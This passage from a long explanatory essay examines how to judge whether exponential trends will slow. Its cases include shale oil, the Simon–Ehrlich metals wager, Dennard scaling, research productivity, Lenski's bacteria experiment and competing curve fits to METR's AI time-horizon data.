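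With shale, US crude oil production reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or 5 billion a year, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). That is about 43% more than in 1970, but the average gain over those 55 years was 0.65% a year, so shale did not bring back the old rate of growth. A new resource can therefore disprove a forecast of permanent decline without restoring the earlier exponential trend.

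### Metals and the Simon–Ehrlich wager

The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to deplete resources and make them more expensive. The economist Julian Simon expected the opposite. Human Progress' *Luck or insight* summarises his argument that people respond to a high price in ways that eventually push it below its old level. In 1980 they agreed to settle the matter with a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose a total of $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and whoever was wrong about the inflation-adjusted price would pay the difference after ten years. All five metals became cheaper, even before adjusting for inflation, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

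Replacements explain part of the fall in prices. Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, listed several that optimists credited: fibre optics and satellites for copper wire, aluminium and plastic for tin packaging, and hard ceramics for tungsten steel. Other causes had little to do with scarcity. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* points out that a cartel had kept tin expensive until the cartel went bankrupt in 1985, and that China's opening greatly increased the supply of tungsten. The institute, which favours free markets, answers the charge that Simon was lucky by saying he was betting on this sort of event, since cartels fail and new suppliers appear.

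The winner of the Simon-Ehrlich bet depends heavily on the decade. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets. The decade starting in 1980 was among his 15 worst, and the decade starting in 1998 was his best. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reports that Simon would have won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s but only four of those starting in the 1990s. Bets that start a year apart share nine years of prices, so they are not independent tests. The 99 bets cover fewer than eleven separate decades, which is too few to distinguish 62% from an even chance.

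The winner also depends on how one measures price. When Human Progress, which sides with Simon, divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers instead of adjusting for consumer prices, Simon won 54.2% of the bets. Pay rises as the whole economy becomes more productive, so a metal can become more affordable even while it gets harder to extract relative to other goods. The choice of metals matters too. *Better lucky than good* (2022) finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not with a carefully built portfolio.

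Extending the bet to 2024 slightly favours Simon. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that only copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980. Measured from 1900, the result is worse for him, since only copper and nickel had become cheaper. Prices show little sign of a lasting trend in either direction, even though consumption grew enormously over the same period. Copper production has risen more than fortyfold since the early 1900s, according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. New deposits, better mining and substitutes roughly kept up with five doublings of demand.

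### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered what happens when several limits act together. Its computer model linked population, agricultural output, industrial output, non-renewable resources and pollution. Murphy, who defends the report, says that most sets of assumptions led to a collapse before 2100, often around the middle of this century. Growth still reversed when the modellers doubled the resources and assumed more substitution, higher efficiency, vigorous recycling and strict pollution controls. The model avoided collapse only if society capped industrial output and matched births to deaths from 1975. The collapses occurred because pollution and depletion took decades to restrain consumption, which by then had exceeded what the world could support.

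Economists attacked the report mainly for leaving out prices, but they also disagreed with its view of technology. In 1973 Robert Solow asked why the productivity of natural resources should not rise steadily, as the productivity of labour does. Much of the dispute depends on whether it will, because in a model like the report's a one-off improvement usually just postpones the collapse, while efficiency that keeps improving faster than output grows can prevent it. Neither the 1972 modellers nor the economists had proof of whether such improvement would continue.

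Later comparisons with data have not settled the matter. Murphy writes that the world has not yet departed significantly from the runs that collapse this century, and that the data rule out the best case, in which the world settles into equilibrium. He considers it too early to call the model wrong. But the agreement is weak evidence for a collapse, because a run that collapses in 2050 looks much like continued growth for most of the time before then. Deming counts the report among the failed predictions and points out that food per person has risen almost continuously, but for the same reason this is weak evidence against a collapse.

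His point about population is stronger. World population growth peaked at about 2.2% a year in 1962 and has slowed since, because birth rates fall as countries industrialise. A 2020 projection puts the peak population at 9.73 billion, in 2064. If that projection is right, one of the exponentials in the model will have ended without a shortage.

### Air speed records

In 1945 a British jet set a world air speed record of 976 km/h. The American SR-71 raised it to about 3,530 km/h in 1976, an average increase of about 4% a year, and that record still stands. If the record had kept rising at the same rate for another fifty years, it would now be more than 28,000 km/h, about the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

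Aircraft got faster through a series of new kinds of engine. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* counts three or four generations, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limit, and then a better one replaced it. After ramjets, nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next kind. This is the blogger's understanding rather than the result of a study, but other facts fit it. In 1967 the rocket-powered X-15 flew at twice the speed of the SR-71, so a faster engine already existed, but an aircraft that burns its fuel in minutes has few customers. Someone who looked only at engineering in 1976 could have listed several promising successors to the ramjet and still forecast the next fifty years wrongly.

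### Transistors after Dennard scaling

Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could make transistors smaller, faster and more numerous without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses when switching is approximately

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every length by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by k and V² by k², while f can rise by k, so the power per transistor falls by k². The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, and the heat per unit of area stays the same. With k at about 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors running 40% faster, at no cost in heat. This is Dennard scaling.

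Dennard scaling ended because voltage could not keep falling. Transistors leak some current even when switched off, and the leakage rises steeply as designers lower the voltage at which they switch on. If voltage stays fixed while clock frequency still rises by a factor of k, the power per transistor no longer falls, and the heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. Clock speeds therefore stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

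Manufacturers turned to parallel computing, in which many processors share the work. Transistors were still shrinking, although at the price of a growing research effort, so there was room for more processors on each chip. How much this helps depends on the task. If a fraction p of the work can run on n processors at once, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

a rule known as Amdahl's law. When p is 95%, even an unlimited number of processors gives a speed-up of only 20. Many ordinary programs therefore gained little. Graphics gained a great deal, and so did neural networks, whose training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications that divide well. A forecast of clock speed and a forecast of total computing power would have looked equally safe in 2000, but only the second came true.

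Parallel chips only partly solved the heat problem. At fixed voltage and speed, power per transistor falls by a factor of k while the number of transistors per unit of area rises by k², so each generation still produces about 40% more heat per unit of area if all its transistors are working. To manage this heat, designers leave parts of a chip idle, improve the cooling, and spread the work over more chips, which need more electricity.

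### A checklist for substitutes

Is the substitute already working at small scale? Forecasters in 2000 could have found the technique that later revived American oil. Hydraulically fractured wells then produced 102,000 barrels a day, less than 2% of the national total, but by 2015 EIA estimated their output at more than 4.3 million barrels a day, about half. Breeder reactors had also worked in experiments by 1956, so a working example is no guarantee. It does at least allow a calculation. If a substitute supplies a share s of the total and grows at the rate g, while the total grows at r, it could supply everything after

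T = ln(1/s)/(g − r)

A substitute with a 2% share that grows by 25% a year, roughly the pace of fracturing after 2000, needs about 22 years to take over a market growing by 7%. If the old resource has two doublings left, it will last about 20 years, so the substitute will be ready slightly too late. The formula assumes that the substitute keeps growing at its early pace. Few do, so the real delay is likely to be longer.

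A substitute's growth depends directly on whether the market price covers its cost, as American shale shows. Oil executives surveyed in March 2026 said that new wells in the two largest shale basins of the Permian region, in Texas and New Mexico, broke even at $63 to $69 a barrel. Oil had averaged $65 in 2025, and in January EIA expected low prices to reduce US production to 13.25 million barrels a day in 2027, as Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Crude Oil Production Dropping in 2026, 2027* (2026) reported. Conflict in the Middle East then cut supply, and the price averaged $84 through August. By November, EIA had raised its 2027 forecast to 14.30 million barrels a day, according to Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026). A substitute that costs more than the old resource can keep supply from collapsing, but the higher price will slow demand growth.

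A new resource may share the old one's bottleneck. Murphy's example is lighting, where gas lamps replaced candles and were followed by incandescent bulbs, halogen lamps, fluorescent tubes and LEDs. The light obtained per unit of energy rose about tenfold per century. But all these lamps are subject to the same theoretical maximum for white light, which the trend would reach before 2100, and no further invention can continue the trend beyond that point. Parallel chips avoid the limit on clock speed but still need power and cooling. Synthetic data, which AI models write to supplement human writing in training, may also inherit the gaps in the data it is derived from.

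Whether a new resource replaces the old one depends partly on who has a reason to pay for its development. This is easier when early sales can fund later stages. A shale company could sell its first barrels into an existing market and use the proceeds to drill more wells. Makers of graphics chips had millions of video game players as customers long before AI companies needed the same hardware. Faster aircraft had no comparable market and depended on governments that wanted them for military use or prestige. The more investment a substitute needs before its first sale, the less its technical feasibility shows that it will be developed.

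### Two readings of the record

One can read these cases as evidence that replacements usually arrive. People turned to oil after coal, shale after conventional oil, and parallel chips after faster ones. Forecasters who assumed that methods would stay the same were often wrong. Simon thought replacements arrive because scarcity creates a reward for finding them.

The other reading is that we mostly study the trends for which people found replacements. Suppose that whenever one of a hundred technologies reaches a limit, there is an even chance that someone finds a successor that keeps the growth going. After four limits, about six of the technologies are still growing. These six will be famous, and each will have passed every limit so far, but each still has only an even chance of passing the next one. Murphy similarly argues that the discovery of fossil fuels, which transformed the economy,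 doesn't guarantee a second such discovery, and he counts no new source of energy in the past fifty years despite a long search.

The five metals Ehrlich picked in 1980 are the best available test, because he chose them in advance and expected them to become scarce. Three of the five were cheaper in real terms 44 years later, which counts against the view that the record looks good only because successful cases were selected. But five metals are a small sample, and demand for metals grows slowly enough to leave decades for exploration and redesign.

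The main reason for caution in applying this record to faster trends is that they leave less time to develop a replacement. A resource with four doublings left lasts forty years if its use grows by 7% a year, but only four if its use doubles annually. Fractured wells took fifteen years to grow from under 2% of American oil production to half. A replacement that took as long would arrive in time at 7% growth, but eleven years too late if use doubled annually.

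## Measuring whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Finding a replacement for a scarce resource takes research, as does improving an existing method. A trend can look steady while the research behind it grows enormously, just as a fishing fleet can keep its catch level for years by sending out more boats. The catch per boat falls long before the total catch does. Economists have applied the same test to ideas by dividing progress by research effort.

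### Progress per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as the rate of improvement in a field divided by the research effort spent on it:

research productivity = percentage growth per year / effective number of researchers

Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, which means that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever and that doubling their number doubles the growth rate. If research productivity falls, growth stays steady only while research effort rises fast enough to make up for it.

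In their working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) usually counted researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average income of college-educated men, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Dividing progress by dollars would have been misleading because wages rise as an economy grows, so the same laboratory costs more every year even if its staff discover as much as before. The adjustment also gives less weight to weaker researchers if they earn less.

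For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" added up the research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Chip density grew at a steady 35% a year, compounded continuously, so it doubled every two years. Sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

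The table gives some of their other results.

| Trend | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
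| Years of life saved from breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| US productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The crop figures in the table count only research on better seeds. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the fall in research productivity shrinks to 12-fold for corn, while research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3% a year, the paper's only case of an increase.

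"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research by counting publications, because research spending is hard to break down by disease. The figures in the table cover only reports of clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Research productivity in cancer had been rising until the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. Publication counts can also rise when scientists publish more from the same amount of research. If all cancer publications are counted, research productivity fell only 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. Research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but then recovered enough that the overall fall by 2014 was only fivefold.

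The economists also tracked publicly listed companies and found declines of around 10% a year. This is probably their weakest evidence. They measured a company's ideas mainly by growth in its sales, market value or workforce, and companies tend to grow more slowly in percentage terms as they mature, however productive their research is.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress across the whole US economy by the growth of total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. This growth rate fell by a little under half after the 1930s, while research effort rose 23-fold. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

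### Jones's model

Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the study, had pointed out in 1995 that research effort was rising much faster than economic growth, and he proposed a model that accounts for it. Let A be the level of technology, such as chip density or productivity, and S the research effort. Leaving out a constant, technology improves according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·S^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as A rises. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below one, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

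g = S^λ/A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same percentage rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and the bottom at β times g. Setting the two equal gives

g = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

An economy that departs from this rate returns to it, because if technology grows faster, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and g falls. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research causes growth within the model, but the long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows, which ultimately depends on population growth. A permanent doubling of research effort permanently raises the level of technology but only temporarily raises its growth rate.

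Suppose that β is 3 and λ is 1. If research effort grows by 4.5% a year, technology grows by 1.5% and doubles every 46 years. Effort must rise eightfold in the same 46 years. If the growth of effort slows to 1.5% a year, the growth of technology gradually falls to 0.5%. If effort stops growing altogether, the solution of the equation is

A(t) = A₀·(1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

where A₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate of technology at the moment when effort stopped growing. The growth rate is then g₀/(1 + βg₀t). It falls from 1.5% to 0.75% after 22 years and to 0.27% after a century. By then technology is 77% better than at the start, whereas continued growth of 1.5% would have made it about 4.5 times better. Exponential growth ends, although improvement never does.

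The model also explains why research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though the chip trend was far easier to sustain. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. Each doubling of A multiplies the effort needed for the same percentage growth by 2^β, which is 1.15 for chips and about 10.6 for the economy. Chip research became much harder each decade only because each decade contained five doublings. β is therefore more useful than the yearly fall in research productivity for judging how long a trend can last. With β at 0.2, another twenty years of Moore's law would take about four times the research effort, provided transistors did not reach a physical size limit.

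A steady trend determines only the ratio λ/β, so it cannot show how much effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work. The ratio is enough to predict growth while effort rises at a steady rate, but once effort stalls, the slowdown depends on β alone. If λ in the example were 0.75, the same data would imply a β of 2.25, and growth would take 30 years to halve instead of 22.

Research effort cannot outgrow the population forever. If 1% of a constant workforce does research and the number of researchers grows by 4.5% a year, everyone will be a researcher after ln(100)/0.045, or about 102 years. If world population peaks in 2064, as projected, the workforce will eventually stop growing too. Bloom and colleagues thought slower growth of research effort might already have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity.

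### Percentage gains or absolute gains

Some critics reject this definition of research productivity. Jason Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline*, objected that it divides a percentage by a headcount. A successful start-up hires more and more people while its revenue grows by a large percentage every year, and nobody concludes that its employees are getting worse at their jobs. Crawford cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who calculated that if research productivity had stayed constant since 1930, the US economy would now be growing by 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million. Alexander concluded that we should expect exponentially rising effort to produce only constant progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the working paper, similarly asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

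The four economists conceded part of this in the paper. They called their definition of an idea a convenience and wrote that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, replied that they would have objected much less to a paper with that title and matching claims. An OECD essay reviewed the debate and found considerable agreement about the data. Constant effort has not produced constant percentage growth, and the dispute is mostly about what to call that.

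Switching to absolute gains reverses the result for chips but not for most of the other trends. In Jones's model with λ equal to 1, the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), so it rises over time if β is below one and falls if β is above one. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the density gained per researcher rose by a factor of about 165,000, even though the percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold. US productivity only about tripled after the 1930s, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell about 14-fold. For corn, whose yield roughly doubled, it fell about 26-fold. The medical results were already absolute, since the economists counted years of life saved and new drugs. In any case, estimating how long exponential growth can last requires knowing how much research a percentage gain takes.

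Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find on this definition, but denies that growth must slow. As far as anyone knows, research productivity was also falling in the early twentieth century, when growth was fastest. If a society spends a fixed share of its output on research, its research budget grows exponentially with output, and he argues that this can pay for the extra effort. But wages rise with output per person, so a fixed share of output hires a fixed share of the population, and the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Crawford recognises that sustaining growth takes more people as well as more money, and he calls the slowdown in population growth "deeply worrying". Reinvestment alone would be enough only if money could buy research without hiring people, for instance from AI systems.

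### How to count the effort

The 18-fold figure for chips depends on which companies' research is counted. Bloom and colleagues got 8-fold with their narrowest measure of the whole industry, 26-fold with a broad one, and 347-fold for Intel alone. The Intel figure is probably so high because Intel was a very young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its spending was bound to grow much faster than the industry's. The blog Nintil instead took the figure as a hint that some companies might be getting worse at research while ideas were no harder to find. Estimates of β from the industry-wide measures range from 0.14 to 0.22, which is fairly narrow for this kind of estimate.

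Graduate pay is also an imperfect measure of researchers' pay, because more people now go to college and the average graduate may be less able than before. If so, the pay of equally able researchers has risen faster than the figures suggest, and research effort has risen more slowly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, tested this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. The yearly fall in research productivity shrank from 5.3% to 4.1% for the economy and from 6.8% to 5.8% for chips. When they instead divided spending by GDP per person, the falls were 4.4% for the economy and 5.6% for chips. A direct count of US researchers showed nearly the same rise in effort as their main method.

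"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also allowed for duplicated research by setting λ to 0.75. Research productivity still fell by 4.1% a year for the economy and 5.1% a year for chips, but it now rose slightly for cancer when all publications were counted.

The decline persists in most trends after these checks, but they do not identify its cause. Researchers may have made the easiest discoveries first. They may also need to learn more before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were filing their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. In either case, the remaining opportunities take more work to exploit. Other possible causes are reversible. Large companies may have shifted towards research that protects their market position, and governments may have spent too little on basic science.

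The dispute was still open in July 2026, when *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) listed the main rival claims: that ideas are becoming easier to produce, that the measurement is flawed, and that new technologies have become less disruptive. It also noted that economists have at least five measures of research productivity, which do not move together. The ratio can fall even if ideas are becoming easier to produce, because it combines the step from research to ideas with the step from ideas to growth, and each new idea may add less to growth. Which step has weakened makes no difference to growth forecasts, but a government that wants to restore growth would need to know.

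### Whether new fields replace exhausted ones

Research may get harder in every existing field without getting harder overall, because people keep opening new fields. Electricity and the internal combustion engine replaced steam power, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. Studies of individual fields, such as corn and chips, cannot measure this effect. Bloom and colleagues addressed it with their result for the whole economy, which includes whatever new fields contributed. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so if new fields had kept research as productive as it was then, the growth rate would also have risen 23-fold, but it fell.

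In the late 1990s, several economists argued that such totals are misleading. A larger economy makes more kinds of product, so total research can grow while the research on each product stays the same. Each product could then improve at a steady rate with constant research productivity. Researchers collected data on individual products mainly to test this argument. The data contradict it for chips and most crops, where research effort on the same product rose many times over without raising its rate of improvement.

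"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" acknowledges one remaining gap in its argument. All the additional research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers invented new ones as successfully as ever. The paper considers this unlikely on theoretical grounds, not from measurement, because a growing society with such productive inventors would have no obvious reason to keep their number fixed. New technology can interrupt the decline in research productivity. During the 1990s boom that commentators called the "new economy", US productivity growth rose by more than research effort did, so research productivity increased slightly before falling again.

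### Bacteria in a constant environment

In human research, effort and opportunity change together, so they are hard to separate. A long experiment with bacteria comes closer to keeping effort constant. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing populations of *Escherichia coli* in flasks, under conditions that have stayed the same since. Random mutations arise constantly, and those that help the cells grow faster tend to spread. Biologists often presumed that such a population must eventually run out of improvements unless its environment changed, according to *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*.

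Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this presumption in 2013 with data from 50,000 generations. They measured fitness, W, by how fast the evolved bacteria grow in competition with their ancestor, so it starts at 1. They then compared two curves, a hyperbola and a power law:

W = 1 + at/(t + b)

W = (1 + bt)^a

Here t is time, and a and b are numbers the researchers chose separately for each curve to fit the data. Improvement slows down on both curves, but only the hyperbola has a ceiling, at 1 + a. Both curves fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. Both have two adjustable numbers, so the power law's better fit was not due to greater flexibility. The researchers also fitted the curves to only the early part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, and used them to predict the rest. The power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola predicted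 too little improvement.

The power law has the same form as the solution of Jones's equation for constant research effort, with a in place of 1/β. The biological mechanism is also similar. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a beneficial mutation gives a smaller advantage to a cell that is already fitter, and lineages with different beneficial mutations compete with each other. A simple model with these two effects produces a power law, so opportunities for improvement can become scarcer without running out. Exponential growth still ends, because under a power law each further gain of a given percentage multiplies the total elapsed time by about the same factor. If fitness rises by 5% between generations 10,000 and 20,000, the next 5% takes until about generation 40,000.

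Even 50,000 generations of data cannot prove that fitness has no ceiling. No cell can divide infinitely fast, and the hyperbola is only one of many curves that level off. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* repeated the comparison with a different measure of fitness per generation, and the power law again fitted better. Shorter experiments are less informative. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compared several models on yeast that had evolved for about 500 generations. The power law was the most probable, but the data did not rule out any of the other models, and in one case a model with a ceiling was almost as probable.

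## Estimating from the curve alone when growth will slow

A forecaster who knows nothing about the resources or research behind a trend can still use the curve itself. For Lenski's bacteria, the curve was enough to tell whether there was a ceiling, but the much shorter record for yeast was not. Most people who ask how long growth can last also have data only from the early part of a curve.

### How little the early part of an S-curve reveals

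In the logistic equation, when a quantity is at 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 5% lower than at the start. If it first doubled every 12 months, it now doubles every 12.6 months.

The level of the curve is no more informative. The solution of the logistic equation is

N(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

with K and r as before and t₀ the date of the inflection point. The exponential that matches its early part is K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the first by the second gives 1 − N/K, so the S-curve lies 5% below the exponential at 5% of the ceiling and 20% below it at 20%. If each measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, the gap is no larger than the error of a single measurement until the inflection point. More data points help, but the forecaster doesn't know the true early growth rate either, and a slightly lower estimate of it hides much of the gap.

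A slowdown can also go from invisible to obvious quickly. Growing from 5% of the ceiling to 50% takes ln(19)/r, or about 4.2 of the original doubling times. For a trend that doubles every four months, that is 17 months.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to measure how far off a fitted ceiling can be. Their rule of thumb is that the ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95%. The first half of the S-curve ends at the inflection point, so the rule applies only once the absolute gain per year has stopped rising. It is also somewhat circular, since checking whether the data cover half of the curve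 requires knowing the ceiling.

Modis, who had fitted curves to real data well over 15,000 times, warned that every fitting program tends to place the ceiling too low and too early, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensated by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

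### Ceilings that forecasters placed too low

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. They got a ceiling of about 197 million people and an inflection point in 1914. The data came close to meeting both of Debecker and Modis's conditions, since the 1910 population of 92 million was 47% of the fitted ceiling and a census is accurate to well within 10%. The forecast stayed accurate for thirty years. The curve gives 149 million for 1950, and the census counted 151 million. But the population passed the fitted ceiling in the 1960s and reached 331 million in 2020.

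The rule of thumb covers only the error from noise in data that follow a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. The American ceiling moved, as France's had after Verhulst. Births rose after the Second World War, and immigration rose after 1965. Modis defends S-curves by arguing that they hold under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that already occurred during the period covered by the data. That doesn't excuse this forecast's error, because waves of immigration and large changes in the birth rate had occurred between 1790 and 1910.

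Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, adds two cases in which forecasters kept expecting a trend to flatten. One is solar power. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report, showed yearly installations levelling off or falling, while actual installations kept growing. The agency says its scenarios show the consequences of stated policies and are not forecasts, which excuses some of the error but doesn't excuse repeating it. The other case is falling birth rates. The United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in various countries would soon slow, but it continued at the old pace. Alexander notes that South Korea's birth rate may finally have stopped falling, though those of Colombia and Chile have not.

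Alexander chose these cases to make fun of people who predicted a ceiling too early, so they can't show how common such errors are. Counting failed forecasts is also misleading. If a trend lasts twenty years, someone who predicts its end every year is wrong about nineteen times, while someone who always predicts that it will continue is wrong once. But that one error may do more harm than the other nineteen, as it would have for anyone who designed airports in 1976 on the assumption that the air speed record would follow its past trend for another fifty years.

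### METR's time horizon

The best-known recent dispute of this kind is about AI. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed human experts on tasks that consisted mostly of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they then fitted the curve

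p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. This curve is also S-shaped, but it compares short and long tasks for a single model and has nothing to do with whether progress will level off over time.

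A time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled newcomer two hours. It does not measure how long the model can work on its own, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

METR's measure has no built-in maximum, unlike a test score, which must flatten as it nears 100%. Suppose a task has n steps, a single error ruins it, and a model gets a fraction e of steps wrong. The model succeeds half the time when (1 − e)^n = 1/2, which gives a horizon n of about 0.69/e. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138, while accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5%. A forecaster has to decide which quantity matters before looking for a ceiling, because the same progress looks like exponential growth in the horizon and a plateau in accuracy.

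When METR plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date of each leading model, the points lay close to a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it did not fit an S-curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and because tiny differences in data from only the left side of an S-curve lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. It had also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

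### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau just as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published and five months before the last model in their data. Pearl and Reed's inflection point also fell close to the end of their data, as one would expect from Modis's warning about early ceilings.

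Ge and colleagues got a different answer from METR partly because they minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised squared errors in its logarithm. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes. A curve that misses GPT-5 by 20% is off by 27 minutes, which adds about 750 to the sum of squares. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at zero is off by 4 minutes, which adds only 16. Minimising this sum will therefore sacrifice the fit to six years of early models for a slightly closer fit to the newest ones. With logarithms, missing by a factor of two adds the same amount for every model.

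Either choice can be reasonable in itself. Squared errors make sense when all the measurements are about equally uncertain. METR's are uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction, whether the horizon is minutes or hours, so the uncertainty is about equal in logarithms, which favours fitting those. When the curve is fitted in hours, the models released between late 2024 and late 2025 mainly determine its shape. Ge and colleagues describe this stretch as linear, like the middle of an S-curve, but a few noisy points from little more than a year can look linear on many kinds of curve.

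Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits far better when errors are measured in hours. By their figures, it typically misses a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But METR never tried to minimise errors in minutes, and the S-curve has three adjustable numbers where the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair. They also tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, because 15 models were too few to set any aside.

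### S-curves multiplied together

The second half of their argument is more interesting. Ge and colleagues suggest that the exponential trend was really two S-curves in succession. Companies first improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data. Then, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, they trained models to reason through a problem step by step before answering. In the two-part model the time horizon is

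h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

where d is the release date, b is base capability, r is reasoning capability (zero for models without such training), and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. Both b and r are logistic curves. The fitted inflection point for base capability was 21 November 2024. For reasoning it was 6 June 2026, still four months away when they published.

They multiply the two parts because each makes the other more useful. They then prove a theorem about a simplified version, the product of k logistic curves with equal steepness and evenly spaced inflection points. This product keeps rising until the last curve flattens, because the percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. In the theorem's units, each factor grows at a rate close to 1 before its inflection point and close to 0 afterwards, so the product's growth rate is roughly the number of factors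 that have not yet flattened. It starts at k, drops by about one at each inflection point, and reaches zero after the last.

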